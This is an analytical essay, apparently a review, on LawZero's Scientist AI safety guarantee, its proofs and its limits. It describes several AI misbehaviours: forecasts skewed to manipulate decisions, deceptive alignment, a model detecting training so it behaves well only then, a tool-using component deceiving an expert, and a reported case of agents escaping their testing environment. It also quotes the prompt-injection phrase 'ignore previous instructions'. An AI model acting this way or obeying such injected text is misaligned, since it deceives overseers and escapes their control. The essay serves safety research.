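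Sometimes any forecast would become wrong once released. In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without the extra care and 20 percent with it. If the forecast is 90 percent, the patients get the care and their risk falls to 20 percent, but if the forecast is 20 percent, they don't get it and their risk is 90 percent. A predictor trained only to be accurate would forecast exactly 70 percent. The patients would get no extra care and 90 percent would die, but the forecast would be off by only 20 percentage points.

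Consequence-invariant training does not solve this on its own. If no forecast is consistent with its own effects, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the Scaffold release the one that comes closest, which is again 70 percent. The guardrail would not block this forecast if withholding it would also result in no extra care. A better Scaffold would release two figures, the risk with extra care and the risk without it.

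LawZero's approach has an advantage here because the Scientist AI Predictor gets no reward for steering the hospital's decision. Hudson shows that a single predictor rewarded for accuracy would distort even these two figures. It would put the risk with extra care above 90 percent so that the hospital would choose no extra care, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Hudson's solution keeps the reward but scores two or more predictors against each other, so that none gains by steering the decision. In toy experiments, this could remove manipulative behaviour that models had already learned.

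LawZero's solution works only if the Predictor accurately predicts what would happen after forecasts that nobody has released. Fornasiere and colleagues say that how to ensure this accuracy is an open problem.

### Goals learned from human text

People write to persuade, sell things and get their way. A network that predicts their writing well has to model these aims, and it might adopt them. LawZero cites an Anthropic finding that training on text mentioning undesirable behaviour makes AI systems more likely to behave that way.

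The rewriting is meant to prevent this. If a character in a novel begs not to be switched off, the Predictor learns that the author wrote those words and searches for an explanation, such as that people fear death. A question in the factual form is then about what is true rather than what the character would say next.

But the network still learns how to imitate people. To show that the rewriting loses no capability, Bengio and colleagues explain how to recover ordinary next-word prediction from the Predictor by asking how likely each possible word is to come next. Doing this repeatedly would produce text that imitates people, including their aims. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore let the public ask questions only in the factual form, and none about how agents would behave. The software around the network enforces those limits, so they don't stop someone who has a copy of the network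 itself.

### Whether strong prediction needs goals

Wiblin raised an old worry that systems which only predict will be less intelligent than agents, because they can't run experiments to learn how things work. Even answering a hard question can involve trying out hypotheses, choosing calculations and consulting sources. A system that does this well looks a lot like an agent whose goal is to find the answer.

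Bengio replies that making the best prediction from the available data is a different task from deciding what data to collect. If two theories fit the data equally well, the Predictor averages over them and has no goal of finding out which is right. People who want to know can use a Scaffold to identify the experiment that would best distinguish the theories, and a guardrail can reject harmful experiments. The Predictor can also learn about the effects of actions from records of what other agents did and what happened next, so it does not have to act itself.

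Bengio and colleagues allow the system to search databases or run code, provided that it does so only to reduce its error on the current question. A trained component may choose which tools to use, as long as its success is measured by lower error. But that component then has a goal, though a narrow one. If it could email an expert, for instance, it might learn to pester or deceive the expert to get a better answer. The objection is therefore partly right, because some goal-directed search remains, though in components that people can inspect and restrict more easily than the Predictor.

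Bengio also expects Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model trained with the same data and computing power, because knowledge of causes carries over better to new situations. Wiblin doubted this because, if it were true, AI companies would have a strong reason to invest in the idea. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that the companies were too absorbed in competing with one another. Settling the dispute will require trained models.

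### Turning the predictor into an agent

A few lines of code would turn a good predictor into an agent. The program lists possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate each one's chance of achieving a goal, and carries out the one with the highest chance. Suppose the goal is to win a contract, and the predictor gives three plans a 40, 60 and 95 percent chance of success. The program carries out the third plan even if it involves bribery. The whole system then has a goal, even though the predictor has none. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not prevent this use.

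Bengio now intends to build agents this way. He told 80,000 Hours that he had overemphasized the Predictor's lack of agency when presenting the idea, given that companies want agents. His program would estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He claimed that the same kind of mathematics gives such an agent similar guarantees, with an exponentially small chance that it achieves a difficult and harmful goal of its own accord.

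The main danger Bengio described is that the part of the system that chooses actions learns to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. He thinks no guardrail can withstand a completely adversarial agent, so he wants one network to both choose actions and estimate their harm. Developers would train it not to favour actions when its estimates of their harm are uncertain. The network would also estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and the system would reject an action if the estimate of its harm was unreliable.

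This should help when the network makes a wrong prediction with low confidence, but not when it makes one with high confidence. Using the same network to propose plans and to approve them could make confident mistakes worse. For example, if the network wrongly predicts that a chemical is harmless, it may both propose a plan that uses the chemical and approve it.

Bengio has not yet published a proof or experiment to support the claim about agents. Bengio and colleagues exclude agents built on the Predictor from their paper and leave arguments for the safety of such agents to future work. They also warn that training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions would violate the theory's conditions.

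### What LawZero has tested

The same paper reports no experiments, but in the interview Bengio described two kinds that LawZero wants to run. In the first, researchers would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch on the rewritten data. They would then compare each model with an ordinary open model of the same size, trained on the same underlying data, on honesty and capability. In the second, they would fine-tune a larger existing model and measure whether it becomes less deceptive as training continues. Fine-tuning is much cheaper and would give a more capable system, but the mathematical guarantee requires training from scratch.

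Bengio said that most of the open models LawZero tried did worse on benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. He suspects that their developers had trained them too closely to the benchmarks. If so, a lower score after Scientist AI training would not show that the new method had made the model less capable.

The experiment on LawZero's research page concerns a different question, whether language models can detect interference with their own internal activity. The researchers used Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. While a model processed one sentence of a text, they either switched off some of its activations, as in the training technique dropout, or added random noise to them. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions, such as which sentence they had disturbed.

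All the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. Qwen3-32B could do this to some extent without examples, and became more accurate as the disturbance grew stronger.

Developers have used dropout during training and sometimes add noise when a model is in use. The researchers therefore discuss whether a model could detect from its own activations that it is being trained, regardless of the text it is given. A deceptive model could use such a signal to behave well only during training. This is a reason to want a predictor with no motive to deceive. However, the experiment used ordinary language models, so it did not test whether LawZero's training method produces such a predictor.

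## How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

LawZero's training never rewards a network for steering events, but it could still produce a dangerous network by accident. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of this. The proof is only a few lines long, but showing that the bound is small is hard.

### What counts as dangerous

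The definition uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 0.7 to them roughly doubles the odds. This raises a 1 percent risk to about 2 percent, and a 20 percent risk to about 33 percent.

A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm event, H, by more than a threshold the designers choose, compared with a system that never answers. This threshold covers everything the system releases over its whole period of use. The guardrail has a separate threshold for each answer.

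The guardrail gets its estimates of harm from the same predictor, so a dangerous predictor is typically one that underestimates harm when the guardrail queries it. Errors on unrelated questions, such as football results, don't make a predictor dangerous unless they lead to H.

To keep the log-odds finite, Bengio and colleagues replace any probability below a fixed minimum with that minimum. If the minimum is one in a million, a 500-fold increase in risk, from one in a billion to one in two million, doesn't count at all. This could matter for the worst disasters, and designers worried about human extinction would need a much lower minimum.

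### The bound and its proof

Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, or distance from the Bayesian posterior, so that those in the same band are about equally accurate. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is the most that training can multiply a band's share of dangerous predictors. The theorem is

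P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To prove it, take any step of training and the band the predictor is in at that step. Before training, the dangerous share of that band was at most R_shell, and training has multiplied it by at most C_bad. The predictor's chance of being dangerous is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell whichever band it is in, so the average over the bands is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

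Suppose R_shell is one in a trillion. If C_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C_bad is a trillion, the bound is 1, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

The theorem assumes only that C_bad is finite. That assumption rules out very little, because no share can exceed 100 percent. If one predictor in a trillion is dangerous, training can multiply that share by at most a trillion. The safety case therefore depends on the claim that C_bad is small enough, and Bengio and colleagues give only an informal argument for that claim.

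For readers who reject the argument, the paper offers a simpler result that doesn't involve C_bad. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the system becomes as safe as one that uses the exact posterior. But developers have to stop training at some point, and they can't use this result to determine whether that point is safe.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

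In a 2025 talk, Bengio explained the idea with the game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough against a reasonable opponent, and a player has to make about 100 moves, a random player has a 0.01^100 chance of winning, or one in 10^200. Similarly, a random predictor is very unlikely to make exactly the errors that a complicated harmful plan requires.

Bengio and colleagues apply this reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to many initially healthy users. Suppose that harming 100 users takes 100 bad replies each, and that the guardrail has to approve every reply. If 1 percent of the predictors in a band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 errors is one in 10^20,000.

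The calculation relies on errors being independent, but a neural network uses the same internal features to answer many questions, so a single flaw can cause thousands of errors. Suppose one predictor in a million fails to recognise that flattery can be harmful, and this alone leads it to approve all 10,000 replies. R_shell is then at least one in a million. Bengio and colleagues call their figure illustrative and correctly point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, though, the calculation gives no reason to expect such a tiny R_shell.

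They also argue that a flaw affecting many answers tends to raise the loss, which moves the predictor into another band. This doesn't reduce R_shell, the share in the worst band. To address this, an appendix to the paper bounds each band separately and weights it by how likely training is to end there. Developers could then ignore a band full of flawed predictors if training almost never ends in it.

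The appendix also gives a geometric argument that does not assume independence. It treats a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with roughly one dimension for each question. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, 100 of them matter to a harmful plan, and the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. On average, those 100 dimensions then contain 1 percent of the squared error. The chance that they contain 5 percent or more is below one in 10^89. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some directions may be much more likely than others. If the loss barely penalises the harmful errors, perhaps because they concern a very rare kind of disaster, the estimate can fail.

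The argument works only if causing H takes many errors or very large ones. For a DNA synthesiser, one wrong answer about one strand may be enough to cause H. If 1 percent of the predictors in some band make that mistake, R_shell is at least 1 percent and the theorem offers little protection. LawZero says in its announcement of the result that the argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes.

The theorem compares a trained predictor with random networks that have the same loss. Bengio described the guarantee to 80,000 Hours as protection against anything that a randomly initialised network could not do without incredible luck. His description sounds more reassuring because a randomly initialised network can do very little. A random network that happened to be as accurate as a trained one would be just as capable, and its typical behaviour is much harder to guess. The paper acknowledges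 that it needs the stronger claim about networks with the same loss.

### Whether training could favour them

C_bad depends on which of many equally accurate predictors training tends to reach. Because the training is consequence-invariant, it does not reward a predictor for causing harm. Bengio and colleagues conclude that training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident, if they shared some feature that training responds to, such as how steeply the loss changes around them.

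C_bad can be large in absolute terms. According to the appendix, its logarithm should be at most roughly proportional to the number of independent errors that the harm requires. For the chatbot's 10,000 errors, C_bad could then be around e^10,000, or 10^4,343. Multiplying that by one in 10^20,000 still leaves a negligible risk. If one flaw causes all the errors, C_bad might be only about 3, but R_shell is one in a million, so the bound is about three in a million. That would still be valuable, though far from astronomically small. These figures also rely on the appendix's expectation about C_bad, which nobody has proved.

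The most serious doubt about C_bad concerns inner optimisers, networks that have learned to plan towards an objective of their own. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that when a model must handle many different inputs, planning can work better than memorising an answer for each one. Any flexible model trained by gradient descent can develop this ability, even if it only predicts the next word. Its objective only has to match the developers' on the training data. Evolution, for example, selected people for leaving more offspring, but people pursue pleasure, love and curiosity. A model that understands it is being trained may also behave well so that training doesn't change its objective, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

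Planners raise C_bad if gradient descent finds them more easily than the other predictors in their band, even if they are no more accurate. Suppose one predictor in a trillion is a planner with a harmful goal, and training reaches such planners a billion times as often as their share would suggest. The chance of getting one is then one in a thousand.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the cause of the harmful errors doesn't matter. An inner optimiser can do harm only by departing from the posterior in a coordinated way, and the loss penalises every departure. Manipulating future data also wouldn't help it during training, because the dataset is fixed.

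However, the penalty could be tiny. Suppose questions about harm make up 1 percent of training, and a predictor gets one in 10,000 of them wrong. Its errors then affect only one training question in a million. Bengio and colleagues require training to give these questions a minimum weight, but they don't propose a figure. In practice, a predictor that errs only on questions unlike any in its training may receive no penalty.

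*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the earlier proposal, objects that training on human data brings back a model that can play a malicious character. Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior may contain models of malicious agents, but they expect this to make the system more cautious. If the Predictor attributes some of the data to a hidden schemer, it should also predict that the schemer will do harm, and the guardrail will then block more answers. This is a good reply if the schemer is in the outside world, but it doesn't help if the network itself has become the schemer. The argument about inner optimisers has to cover that case.

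### Knowledge that the answers leave out

A network may encode information that its answers don't reflect. For example, its internal activations might distinguish toxic strands from harmless ones while its output probabilities do not. Getting such information into a model's answers is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano and colleagues set out in 2021.

Scientist AI addresses part of this problem by having the model reason in ordinary sentences, each with a probability that affects the final answer. If the Explainer's statements about a strand imply a 19 percent chance of illness but the Predictor gives 1 percent, training penalises the contradiction.

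*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, warns that consistent behaviour or explanations don't by themselves guarantee honesty. A predictor could be consistent and still understate, by matching amounts, a strand's toxicity, the chance that it makes people ill and the number of cases doctors will report. Data on actual cases would expose the error, but none exist for a strand that nobody has made yet.

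In the talk, Bengio said that the design does not fully solve the problem and argued that it doesn't need to. He treated the predictor as sorting statements into true, false and unknown. It might label a statement "unknown" despite having the information to classify it, but people could trust its confident answers. Because future harm is uncertain, people would ask whether its probability lies within a certain range, which is a question with a definite answer. If the guardrail blocks whenever the answer is "unknown", unnecessary "unknown" answers make the system less useful but not less safe. However, Bengio's argument for trusting confident answers holds only in the limit of increasing data and computation, so a real predictor can still give a wrong answer with high confidence.

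Bengio and colleagues concede that some knowledge may never surface because the network can't express it in words. They argue that hidden knowledge can do harm only through coordinated errors, which the theorem already covers. The logic is sound, but it makes their case depend even more on R_shell and C_bad, which nobody has measured.

### Safe according to the posterior

Danger in the theorem is defined relative to the posterior, under which the risk of the unfamiliar DNA order was about 1 percent even if the true risk was 90 percent. A predictor that gives the same wrong estimate is not dangerous under the definition, because its estimate matches what the evidence supports.

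The theorem therefore limits only the danger that training adds to any danger caused by gaps in the evidence. Bengio and colleagues have to assume separately that a system using the exact posterior would stay below the threshold for as long as it is used. If this assumption is false, the most accurate predictors are dangerous, and further training increases the danger. They also assume that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the posterior towards harm.

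### A claim about training runs

The probability in the theorem comes from the randomness of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A bound of one in a billion means that if developers could repeat the training a billion times, they should expect at most about one dangerous predictor. They can't use the bound to tell whether the predictor they have is dangerous, and if it is, every copy they release has the same flaw.

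The bound also applies to each step of training separately. Developers often save many versions of a network during training and release the one that scores best. If they save 1,000 versions and the bound for each is one in a billion, the chance that at least one version is dangerous could be as high as one in a million. Unless they can show that the scoring doesn't favour dangerous versions, they should use the higher figure.

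Inspecting the finished network would help, but inspection has a limit similar to the one on perfect guardrails. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any algorithm for judging whether agents are safe is wrong about some agent. The proof constructs an agent that runs the algorithm on itself and does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. The Predictor only returns probabilities, so it can do much less than such an agent, and inspection might still work well on it.

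*AI Safety* (2026) adopts Scientist AI as one part of a larger system and adds independent verification and operational controls. This is sensible because the guarantee is about training runs, and those controls could still prevent harm if a run turned out badly.

In its announcement, LawZero calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The theorem supports that wording, but not LawZero's unqualified claim in *The Case for Scientist AI* that the training "does not produce a schemer".

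### What researchers could measure

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute R_shell or C_bad directly in practice. Sampling can't show that R_shell is tiny either. To establish with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in a trillion predictors in a band are dangerous, researchers would have to examine about three trillion of them and find no dangerous ones. Low-loss networks are also so rare that random sampling would be unlikely to find even one.

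One proposal is to borrow methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states of a system have a given energy, and to use the loss in place of energy. A candidate method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, adds noise to training so that it keeps moving among different networks instead of settling on one.

Showing that R_shell is too large would be easier. If testers search a narrow band and find that many of its predictors are dangerous, the safety case fails for that harm. If they find none, they may have looked in the wrong places.

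To investigate C_bad, researchers could compare predictors with the same loss and check whether the features that guide training, such as gradients, also predict which ones are dangerous. If they do, training could favour the dangerous ones. Truly dangerous predictors should be too rare to study, so researchers would need a stand-in, such as predictors that underestimate harm on a small set of questions. The exploding bandit would be a good place to start, because researchers can compute its posterior exactly and use it to measure every error.

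These tests should run throughout training, because C_bad has to cover the worst step. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested successive versions of the language model OLMo-3. It points out that safety can both improve and worsen during training, so comparing only the start and the end can miss changes. Its evidence is limited to one model family and one benchmark, and it comes from reinforcement learning, which Scientist AI's training excludes.

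Adding noise to training might also lower C_bad. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this noise is one of the properties that make the guarantee possible. The later paper more cautiously suggests that noise may keep training from concentrating on dangerous predictors by accident, and it leaves the size of the effect to future theory and experiments.

None of these measurements would extend the theorem to a fine-tuned language model. Fine-tuning starts from a network that has already learned to imitate people, and dangerous predictors could be far more common among such networks than among random ones. Bengio still expects an early system that doesn't meet all the conditions to be "probably fine" as a guardrail.

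## Harm from misuse and from systems without a guarantee

Even if LawZero's training works as intended, people can use the Predictor to do harm. Bengio and colleagues exclude "misuse by humans who intentionally deploy an honest [Scientist AI] Predictor in harmful ways" from their safety argument. They also exclude adversarial queries, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and agents built on top of the Predictor. Guaranteed-safe AI has similar gaps, and neither approach addresses a rival's system that has no guarantee.

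### Honest answers to harmful questions

Suppose a poisoner has 20 recipes for a toxin, only one of which works, and needs a month to test each one (the figures are made up). Testing them in random order would take him 10 or 11 months on average. If an honest predictor correctly identifies the working recipe, he needs only one month. More accurate answers help him more, even though the predictor has no goal of helping him.

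The guardrail may still stop the poisoner, because the Predictor also estimates what people would do with an answer. But that estimate has to be based on his questions, and he can claim to be a toxicologist. If only one in 10,000 people who ask a certain question is a poisoner, and nothing in the wording distinguishes him from the rest, the guardrail has to either answer him or turn away 9,999 honest users.

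People can also attack the system through the text it reads. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides a command such as "ignore previous instructions" in a web page, and an AI system that reads the page may obey it. Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to resist this because its training data is rewritten to present such text as a record that somebody wrote those words, not as an order. They accept that an attacker might still corrupt the training data or the component that rewrites it. The rewriting also protects less well against a question worded to make the network underestimate harm.

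### When the owner removes the guardrail

The guardrail is code in the Scaffold, outside the neural network. An owner can delete it, raise its threshold, or redefine the harm event, H, to leave out whatever they are planning. LawZero's theorem covers only a predictor that operates behind the guardrail, so it does not apply if someone removes the guardrail.

A thief can misuse a stolen copy in the same way. Tegmark and Omohundro note that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, someone leaked its weights within a week. Developers train ordinary chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so a thief first has to trick the model or train the refusals away, which is often easy. The Predictor has no trained refusals, so a stolen copy could be even easier to misuse.

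Guaranteed-safe AI has an advantage against misuse if the developers release only the narrow system they verified. A controller that balances an electricity grid is of little use to someone trying to poison people. But the powerful AI that designed the controller would be very useful to them, and a proof about the controller doesn't protect that AI from theft.

### Rivals without a guarantee

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 percent. If one developer adopts a guarantee that cuts its own risk to one in a million, the total falls only to about 8.6 percent. Even if nine adopt it, the tenth keeps the total at about 1 percent. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions are not enough unless developers adopt them worldwide.

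Clément Delangue, co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had escaped their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A guarantee on Hugging Face's own models would not have prevented this, because the agents were another developer's.

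Delangue added that his company used a Chinese model to help defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions. None of these tools had a quantitative guarantee, but the case shows that safeguards can drive away even well-intentioned users. A guardrail cautious enough to support a guarantee might drive away more of them.

### What a guarantee costs

A system loses some capability when it refuses safe requests. It can also lose capability if designers have to replace a neural network with simpler software that they can verify. Tegmark and Omohundro expect this second loss to be small, because they think neural networks are mainly better at learning, and that ordinary code could run a good algorithm just as efficiently once a network has discovered it. This assumes that somebody can extract the algorithm from the network. They concede that an AI able to turn all its own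 knowledge into code may have to be at least as capable as AGI, and so could come too late. They therefore also propose having a second AI examine the first.

Guarantees also take time that developers may not have. LawZero has moved to shorter-term research goals because Bengio now expects things to go wrong sooner, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. The work also takes a lot of money. LawZero plans to raise billions more on top of the Canadian and German funding, Bengio wrote in October in *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026).

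Tegmark and Omohundro think society should accept very large costs for safety. They put the world's annual output at $105 trillion and ask whether survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. They argue that if no proof exists that a computer system is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a hostile AI may find it. This is right in principle for a finite computer and a precisely stated property. But a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find, so a system without a known proof may be safe. Even if a guarantee is worth trillions to humanity, the company that pays for it receives only a tiny part of the benefit.

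Developers therefore have an incentive to skip expensive safety measures, whose cost Dalrymple and colleagues call a "safety tax". They argue that developers could spread much of the cost of a guarantee over many systems, whereas they presumably have to repeat thorough tests for each new one. Suppose specifications and verification tools cost $1 billion to develop and $1 million to apply to each system, while testing costs $20 million per system. The guarantee is then cheaper in total from the 53rd system onwards, and for 100 systems it costs $1.1 billion, compared with $2 billion for testing.

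This reply works best for the tools. A good prover can be used in every industry, but a model of disease built for a DNA synthesiser is no use for a self-driving car. Somebody also has to pay the first billion, and a company that waits can use the results without having paid. The loss of capability doesn't shrink as more systems are certified either, because each one is prevented from doing some useful work for as long as it runs.

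### Proposals for closing the gap

Several proposals try to limit harm from people who don't want a guarantee or would remove one. Each relies on an assumption that the original guarantee did not need:

| Proposal | Harm it would limit | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that run only code with a proof of safety | Misuse by owners and thieves, and harm from rivals' unproven AI | Nobody can get enough chips without the lock |
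| Locked DNA synthesisers | Pathogens made from synthetic DNA, whichever AI designed them | Every machine has the lock, and its specification covers the dangerous sequences |
| Verified infrastructure | Attacks through the verified software, whoever launches them | Attackers have no other way in |
| Certificates that rivals exchange | Secret breaches of a safety agreement | Each side runs only the systems it has certified |
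| Guardrails and safety evidence required by law | Harm from developers who would otherwise cut corners | Regulators can judge the evidence and reach every developer |
| A slowdown in training | Harm from more capable future systems | The major powers take part and can detect cheating |

### Locks in hardware

To deal with owners who delete guardrails, Tegmark and Omohundro propose putting the check into hardware. They define provably compliant hardware as physical equipment that provably meets a formal specification, such as a chip that will not run code without a proof. Before the machine acts, a secure component checks that the action complies with a set of rules they call a provable contract. If the owner deletes software, the machine stops working.

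They would put such locks at every stage of a biological attack. Design software would not release a virus without a proof that it is harmless, data centres would not run uncertified AI, synthesisers would not make the DNA, and drones would not take off to spread the virus. An attacker would have to get past all of these. But if the design software and the synthesiser use the same flawed definition of a pathogen, a virus which that definition misses would pass both checks.

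The locks also have to withstand an owner who keeps the machine at home and has plenty of time to attack it. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that would trigger the deletion of the machine's cryptographic keys if they detected changes in, for example, temperature, electric fields or acceleration. They want a proof that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack, and list this as an open research problem. They also warn that attackers could set off the sensors to disable machines. A hospital that relied on a locked device could lose it this way.

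A lock's security also depends on how people use it. A formal proof that the lock opens only with the right code would hold even if people chose a code that was easy to guess. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years.

The hardest problem is covering the chips and synthesisers that people already own, which have no such locks. An attacker needs only one unlocked synthesiser, but training a frontier AI takes a huge number of advanced chips, so a chip lock could slow down a new developer even if some unlocked chips remained. It would do much less to stop someone from running a stolen model, which takes far fewer chips.

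### Defences and certificates

Verified infrastructure avoids much of the adoption problem, because whoever installs it gets the benefit. Dalrymple and colleagues think weaknesses in the computers that run critical infrastructure may be one of the biggest sources of catastrophic risk. They also propose having AI manage data centres under a specification that blocks unauthorised programs and enforces legal limits on computing. This could help governments limit AI training, but only in data centres whose owners install it.

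Certificates could help rivals who want to cooperate but don't trust each other. Two countries could agree on a specification, and each could check the other's proof with its own software. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, several of which succeeded largely because the parties could verify that nobody was diverting nuclear activities to military use. The countries might not have to reveal their code, because zero-knowledge proofs can show that a statement is true without disclosing why.

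A certificate establishes only that a particular system meets the specification, so a country could certify one AI and secretly run another. Nuclear inspectors, by comparison, look for undeclared material. To detect an undeclared AI, the other side would have to know where the large data centres are and what they are running, which requires inspections or trusted hardware.

### Laws and a slowdown

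Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal to the approval of medicines. Just as a company has to convince government experts that a drug is safe before selling it, a developer of potentially harmful AI would have to prove that the AI meets standards set by society. Providers of powerful hardware would have to block any code without such a proof.

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, Bengio called for a less formal approach based on licences and liability insurance for frontier AI. Developers would have to report security incidents, using a common definition. They would also have to show independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before deploying it. If the experts demanded strong evidence, this requirement would at first work much like a halt, because nobody can yet provide such evidence for the most capable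 systems.

Bengio wants something close to a halt for now. He told CBS News that the world urgently needs to stop the advance towards more capable systems that nobody is sure how to control, and that the most acute problem is the computing power used to train the next generation. He thinks a guarantee on one company's model would not be enough, partly because models can leak and others can copy the methods. Slowing training would give researchers time to develop guarantees, but it would not prevent misuse of models that already exist.

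International agreement looks difficult. At the September meeting, China's ambassador called for more international cooperation, while White House science adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulatory scheme, The Indian Express reported. President Trump has rejected a slowdown because he doesn't want the United States to lose its lead over China, according to Digi24's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” spune că reglementarea AI se apropie de un punct*. Bengio himself cites a discouraging precedent. In 1946, the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, but the plan collapsed within a year.

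Critics also describe the leading AI companies' support for a slowdown as regulatory capture, meaning that the companies would use safety rules to burden smaller competitors. According to Digi24, Bengio replied that slower growth would cost the leading companies money. That is a reason to doubt that their motives are purely selfish, but a rule that costs the leaders money can still protect them if it costs newcomers more.

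Bengio's expectations of government action have varied. In September he was more optimistic than many observers, because public concern was growing and he thought governments were close to acting as quickly as they did at the start of the COVID pandemic. In October he wrote that he did not think sufficient regulation was on track to arrive in time, and urged staff who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies.

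### Power in a few hands

A government could use a verified AI to monitor phone calls and choose opponents for arrest without ever violating a specification that forbids deaths and data leaks. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. An AI that provably does what its owner asks would remove that obstacle, so a guarantee can make the system more useful for oppression.

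Bengio lists concentration of power as one of three global threats from AI, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control. He told CBS News that even if researchers solved alignment, people could use powerful AI against one another for wealth or power, or out of hatred. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that no amount of technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its government.

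The hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro propose could make this problem worse. If every advanced chip runs only approved code, whoever sets the approval rules has power over everyone who uses one. They would add rules for changing those rules, such as a voting procedure, and the hardware would enforce these too. That could stop someone from ignoring a vote, but it wouldn't stop a powerful group from designing the procedure in its own favour.

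Designers could also treat concentration of power as a harm to avoid. Bengio and colleagues suggest an H in which the system causes a single actor, either the AI or someone else, to accumulate economic, computational or political resources beyond some threshold. The guardrail would then have to distinguish a company that grows by selling a better medicine from one that is taking control of a market, and thousands of individually harmless answers might contribute to either. An owner who wants power also has a reason to leave this H out.

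Dalrymple and colleagues hope that written specifications will make democratic oversight easier. This works only if the owner must publish the specification and outsiders can change it. For that reason, Bengio wants the limits on AI to come from outside the companies. He favours governing AI through institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards, and thinks democracies will need extremely strong institutions to resist the temptation to abuse AI (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

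LawZero has tried to set an example through its board and mission. HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume afirmă că a devenit mult mai* reports that the board includes Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and that LawZero's stated mission is to develop AI as a global public good. The board can oversee how LawZero uses its own system, but a company or government that builds a Predictor from LawZero's published work can choose a different H.

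## Harm from many systems that each meet their guarantee

If every developer adopted a safety guarantee and nobody removed a guardrail, misuse and unguarded rivals would matter much less. The overall risk could still be high, because each guarantee covers one system and some harms come from the combined effects of many systems.

Bengio and colleagues measure a system's contribution to harm by how much it raises the log-odds of the harm event, H. Let H be a collapse of the banking system, with a 0.1 percent chance this year, and let each bank's AI add at most 0.01 to the log-odds (the figures are made up). One such system raises the risk to about 0.101 percent. If 500 banks each install one and the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 5, which multiplies the odds by e^5, or about 148. The odds go from about 0.001 to 0.149, and the probability of a collapse is

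0.149 / 1.149 ≈ 0.13

or 13 percent, although every bank has kept within its limit.

This calculation assumes that each system adds 0.01 to the log-odds of a collapse, whatever the others do. That is roughly right if a collapse requires many safeguards to fail together and each system makes a different safeguard 1 percent more likely to fail. If each system instead has its own way of causing a collapse, the probabilities add rather than the log-odds, and the total is about 0.6 percent. If all 500 weaken the same safeguard and the first does all the damage, the risk stays near 0.101 percent. No one can tell which of these cases applies from a guarantee about one system.

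The risk also depends on whether the systems' errors are correlated. Suppose each of 500 systems has a 1 percent chance per day of a serious error, and a collapse takes 50 errors on the same day. The daily chance of a collapse is below one in 10^30 if the errors are independent, but 1 percent if the systems are copies of one model and always fail together. Correlation instead lowers the risk when a single error is enough to cause the harm, because the daily chance of at least one error is 99 percent for independent systems and 1 percent for the copies.

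### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* proves with a simple example that agents that are each safe alone can be dangerous together. A sender only sends a number, and a receiver does something dangerous if it receives one particular number and otherwise stops. Each is safe alone because the sender can't do anything dangerous and the receiver never gets its number. But if the sender sends the receiver's number, the receiver does the dangerous thing.

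A regulator who approves agents one at a time therefore can't get every pair right. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so a standard that allows every safe pair has to approve all four agents. It would then also allow sender 1 to work with receiver 1, which is unsafe. The regulator could ban all such receivers, but that would rule out many safe pairs.

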